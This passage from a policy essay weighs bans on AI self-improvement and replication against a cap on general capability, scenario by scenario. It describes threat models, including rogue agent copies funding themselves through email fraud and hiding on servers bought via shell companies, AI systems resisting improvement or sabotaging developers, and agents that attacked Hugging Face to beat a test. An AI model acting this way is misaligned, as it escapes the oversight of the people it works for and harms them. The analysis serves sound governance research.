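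The strongest objection is that researchers need chips to run experiments, as well as ideas. By one estimate, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments. If ideas and experiments are both essential, a million automated researchers sharing the same chips will spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Training a new model also takes months, however clever its designers are. Eth and Davidson accept that both limits would slow the loop, but think it could still accelerate, because better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

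That reply is less convincing if better algorithms help mainly at large scale, and there is good evidence that they do. In the extreme case, each algorithmic advance would need a matching increase in training compute to have any effect, and a company with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop making progress. AI may also speed up only part of the work, in which case the rest would limit the total gain (Amdahl's law). *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples, which would produce a spurt of progress and then a slowdown.

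### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without added staff or chips, while people still do much of the research.

Their test multiplies three numbers. The first is the return to research, *r*, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. The second is the gain in AI capability from better algorithms, about 4.5 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index for each doubling of efficiency. The third is how much each point on the index adds to research effort, for which there is almost no direct evidence. With the first two numbers fixed, the product exceeds 1 if each point adds at least 15% to research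 effort.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point adds to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when nobody had shown convincingly that AI sped engineers up at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high, and note that a gain in staff productivity raises research output by less, because labour is only one of the inputs. They also expect the percentage gain per point to keep rising.

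Their answer for now is therefore no, but it depends heavily on the estimate of *r*. They cite another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency across the whole process grows tenfold a year. If research effort still grew threefold, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which is below 9%. But effort is probably growing faster than threefold now, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower *r* and raise the threshold again. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

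A ban is meant to take effect before AI self-improvement accelerates, but there may be no visible level of capability at which to apply it. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, each small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and below 1 the effect dies away. The number depends on how the research process is organised, and it can pass 1 at any level of capability, before any speed-up is visible. A cap on capability might therefore permit a self-improvement loop that had already started.

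The cap could still stop the loop at the limit if the regulator tested often enough. If *r* were 1.2 and the first doubling took a month, a company could pass one six-monthly test and have software more than 500 times as efficient by the next. The cap might also be based on the wrong measure. Cunningham and colleagues expect any early acceleration to be concentrated in skills that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A system that was extraordinary at these but ordinary at everything else might not count as generally superhuman.

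A self-improvement ban addresses this scenario directly, and would block it if people had to do real work in every cycle. If they only had to sign off on each cycle, the loop could continue almost as before. A replication ban would not apply, because the company would approve every copy of its automated researchers.

### Whether AI systems would want to improve themselves

The classic worry is that an AI would improve itself without being told to, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because a much more capable AI is dangerous to its creator if their goals differ, whether the creator is a person or a machine. Salib writes of AI systems' "fears", but says readers can take the word as a metaphor, meaning that systems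 capable of planning would act as if they had such fears.

Suppose people train an AI to make paper clips. It earns its rewards by bending metal, so it comes to value bending metal more than paper clips. It then trains a better successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster and comes to value casting. The original now has a rival that will use up all the metal, although both had the same official goal. The original also can't directly pass on its goal of bending metal, because that goal is spread over billions of weights that it can't read any better than people can.

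Salib's prediction depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: to improve themselves, to recognise the risk of doing so, and to give an improved system the same goals as their own. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest and passing on goals the hardest. If so, an AI would understand the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved the problem. Progress would then level off for a time at around human ability, at least if the decision were up to the AI systems. A system that could improve itself and preserve its goals before it could recognise the risk would improve itself as far as possible without pausing.

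The argument also applies to copying. Even an exact copy may compete with the original if the original's goal refers to itself, such as maximising the metal that *it* bends. Salib thinks such goals are likely because developers usually reward a model for its own actions.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face do not fit this view easily, since some of them accepted experiments that were likely to end their own runs to help the others. However, they were all trying to defeat the same test and had no successors with different goals to worry about.

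A more serious limit is that the argument concerns what an AI would choose, but companies make that choice. Anthropic and OpenAI have their models write training code, grade answers and run experiments. Each request is small, and the instance that receives it seldom decides whether a successor should exist. A model that refused would be a poor product, and its developer would probably train it to comply. Salib recognises that people could build superintelligence without AI help, and that competition may explain why they keep improving AI despite the risks. He believes AI systems could cooperate to resist improvement, but systems that secretly sabotaged their developers' research would already have escaped human control.

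If Salib is right, legislators have less reason to fear an AI improving itself without being told to, and the ban mainly has to address self-improvement that companies order.

### Rogue copies on the internet

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), summarised by Longterm Wiki, describes AI agents that copy themselves outside anyone's control, earn money, and use it to buy computing power for more copies. METR's researchers had expected two obstacles to this, but came to think that neither was decisive.

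One possible barrier was money, but METR estimated that agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year from 5% of the market in business email scams, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. The other was hardware. Reputable cloud providers ask who their customers are, but agents could buy chips at retail or sign contracts through shell companies. If the agents were as good as human experts in computer security, the authorities would probably find it impractical to track down all their hidden machines. METR found no decisive barrier to the agents reaching a population equivalent to thousands or even millions of human workers.

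The staff disagreed about how likely this was and about whether agents with only the minimum ability would reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips or the equivalent. At $30,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost $300 million, about a year's income from the scams.

People also disagree about whether such a population could threaten humanity. Those who think it could say that rogue agents would not need superhuman ability. They could split into hundreds of cells, each with its own security, and governments have rarely managed to eliminate insurgent groups or criminal hackers organised in this way. Doubters reply that, although the agents' crimes would be hard to stop, it would be easier to stop them from buying the suitable chips that every copy needs. The other side answers that a government would then have to control the sale and rental of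 ordinary eight-chip servers, which many legitimate businesses use.

A better argument from the doubters is that AI companies and governments could run far more copies of equally good or better models, and could use them to hunt the rogue ones. The rogue agents would also fall behind as new models came out, unless they could improve themselves or steal the new weights. Replication without superior ability therefore looks like a serious crime problem that is very hard to end, and a route to takeover only if something else gives the copies an advantage. METR seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. According to Pulse Augur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR gave a specific replication threshold lower priority than tests of general autonomy and of the ability to adapt.

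Replication still makes mistakes permanent, because a developer can no longer correct a model's flaws once copies of it are running on ten thousand hidden servers.

A replication ban would have limited power to stop an escaped agent from copying itself, because it binds the developer and not the agent. It would make companies guard their weights and account for every copy, which would delay this scenario. It would do nothing about models whose weights anyone can download. Some agents might also replicate without weights, by copying their instructions and memory to a new machine and paying for access to a commercial model. The provider could stop this by closing the account, if it noticed.

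A ban on self-improvement would not stop AI agents from spreading, since agents that rob companies will not obey a rule on research. A cap would not stop the spread either, because models available in 2026 could already copy themselves to poorly defended servers, but it would limit how capable the copies could be.

### Trusted systems that never copy or improve themselves

Suppose that over ten years governments, banks and armies hand more and more decisions to AI systems. Every copy is licensed, and none of the systems does AI research. They work well, and the people who once did the jobs retire. If the systems then pursue something their owners do not want, nobody may be able to run the banks or the supply lines without them. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, a personal essay, describes a similar danger from AI at roughly human level, well short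 of superintelligence.

Neither function ban applies to this scenario. A cap at superintelligence wouldn't prevent it either, because the systems' power comes from the positions people gave them. A much lower cap might, if it kept AI from becoming capable enough for anyone to trust it with such work.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a similar emphasis but are far less alarmed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. On this view, how much power people give AI systems matters more than how capable the systems are. They also think people will hand over that power slowly. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to rebuild them around it. A survey in August 2024 found that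 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. In medicine and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences, regulation slows adoption further.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the best protection is to regulate each use of AI as it appears. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock-market crash in 2010, for example, regulators introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent, and they warn that drastic measures based on fear of it would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

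Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the trusted-systems scenario well, and a ban on research does nothing about a careless defence ministry. It fits AI companies less well. Anthropic's staff had no regulator to satisfy and no factory to rebuild, and the share of their merged code written by Claude rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in about 15 months. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly copies of a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the harm came before deployment in the usual sense. The limits on speed that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weakest inside the companies that build AI, which are the companies the self-improvement ban targets.

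### Scaling led by people

A self-improvement ban leaves human researchers free to build more powerful systems, and figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that they could make a lot of progress. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. Together, these trends increase the effective scale of training at least 12-fold each year, or about 250,000-fold in five years. People did most of the work behind them before AI was much help.

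The trends may not last, but for reasons unrelated to the ban. Companies may run short of electricity or money, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

A feedback loop also runs through money. A better AI model earns more, the company spends the income on chips and data, and the next model is better still. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this loop can in principle sustain an acceleration by itself, even if no AI system does any research. They expect it to be slower than the loop through algorithms. Neither *A Narrow Path* nor the British draft would restrict it.

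The self-improvement ban would still cause some delay. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's own work. If a ban removed all of that help, a point two years away would be four years away, or between two and a half and six years away using METR's interval of 1.3 to 3. The delay is worthwhile if governments use the time, but capabilities would still reach the same point. A replication ban would make no difference. A cap would block this route because it applies to the system regardless of who designed it.

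### A small group that seizes power

Cunningham and colleagues mention two ways fast progress could concentrate power. Political leaders might gain a temporary surge of real power while laws and institutions lagged behind, and use it to capture those institutions. A company or government's small technical lead might also become very large. As an example, they imagine Anthropic or the US government holding capabilities vastly superior to anyone else's.

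A group like this would not need a disobedient AI. It could order its systems to run as many copies as it wanted, to improve one another under its supervision, and to do the work of soldiers and officials who might have refused. A ban on copying "without human approval" protects against AI that acts alone, but it would not stop this group, which would approve the copying.

A self-improvement ban that required slow human work would delay such a group and give its rivals time to catch up. A cap would do more, because it limits how far ahead anyone can get. But a group with millions of human-level systems might still seize power if nobody else had them. Governments would enforce either rule, and in some scenarios the group seizing power is the government. A ban that exempted a secret state programme would increase the danger by removing its competitors.

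### The scenarios side by side

| Scenario | Self-improvement ban | Replication ban | Cap on general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway loop inside a company | Blocks it if people must do real work in each cycle; misses it if a signature is enough | Misses it, because the company approves the copies | Blocks it if tests are frequent and cover narrow skills |
| Rogue copies on the internet | Misses it | Delays it; no effect on models already published | Misses the spread, but limits the copies' ability |
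| Trusted systems in wide use | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, unless the cap is well below superintelligence |
| Human-led scaling | Delays it | Misses it | Blocks it |
| Small group seizing power | Delays it, if the group obeys | Misses it, because the group approves the copies | Delays it, and narrows the group's lead |

The cap does best in this comparison, partly because we assume that companies obey. Someone must also be able to set the cap and measure a system against it, which nobody can yet do well.

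### The case for banning functions

The best argument for function bans is that they can apply earlier than caps. A cap has no effect until a system approaches the limit, and in the runaway scenario the final approach could take only weeks. A rule that a person must approve each stage of research applies from the day it passes, while systems are still weak enough for inspectors to learn from their mistakes. This is a large advantage if a self-improvement loop can begin before anyone sees AI progress accelerate.

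The two bans are also narrower than a cap at human level. Neither would affect a hospital that uses AI to read scans. A ban on acts of replication would prevent almost nothing people want to do, because hardly anybody wants unapproved copies. A ban on self-improvement would slow AI research and postpone whatever benefits better models bring, but the restrictions would fall on a small number of wealthy companies. A cap at human level would forbid the systems that might find new medicines or materials, no matter who built them or how carefully.

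Rapid AI progress is also dangerous in itself. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a sudden rise in capability leaves less time to put safeguards in place, and that institutions may lag behind. A ban on self-improvement addresses this danger by delaying progress, even where it doesn't prevent it. The delay also helps in scenarios that have little to do with self-improvement, because legislators could use the time to write rules on military uses or find a better way to measure AI ability.

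### The case for capping general capability

The best argument for a cap is that it is harder to get round than a self-improvement ban. Under a ban, a company can still hire more researchers, buy more chips, reinvest its profits or have a person approve everything the AI does. Any of these can lead to a system that no one controls, and a cap would forbid that system however the company built it. The regulator would also not need to know how much of the research AI did, which is the hardest thing for inspectors to determine.

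A cap also fits the most feared cases better than a ban on either function would. Rogue copies threaten humanity mainly if they are more capable than the systems defending against them, and a runaway self-improvement loop is dangerous because of the systems it produces. A ban on either function would cover many weak systems that pose no danger of takeover, such as Hintze's tiny programs.

The usual objection to capping general ability is that nobody has a scale for it. This is a serious problem, but regulators could combine compute with benchmarks, as ControlAI proposes, and set the limit low enough to allow for error. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning has most force against a low limit. If AI is an ordinary technology, such a limit would give up decades of benefits to prevent a takeover that was never going to happen, and a ban on self-improvement would be a smaller mistake.

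The two rules can also make up for each other's weaknesses. If AI research could run unchecked below a cap, a regulator might have to test every few weeks and would need access to unreleased models. If each research cycle required several months of human work, testing twice a year would probably be enough to show that models were approaching the cap.
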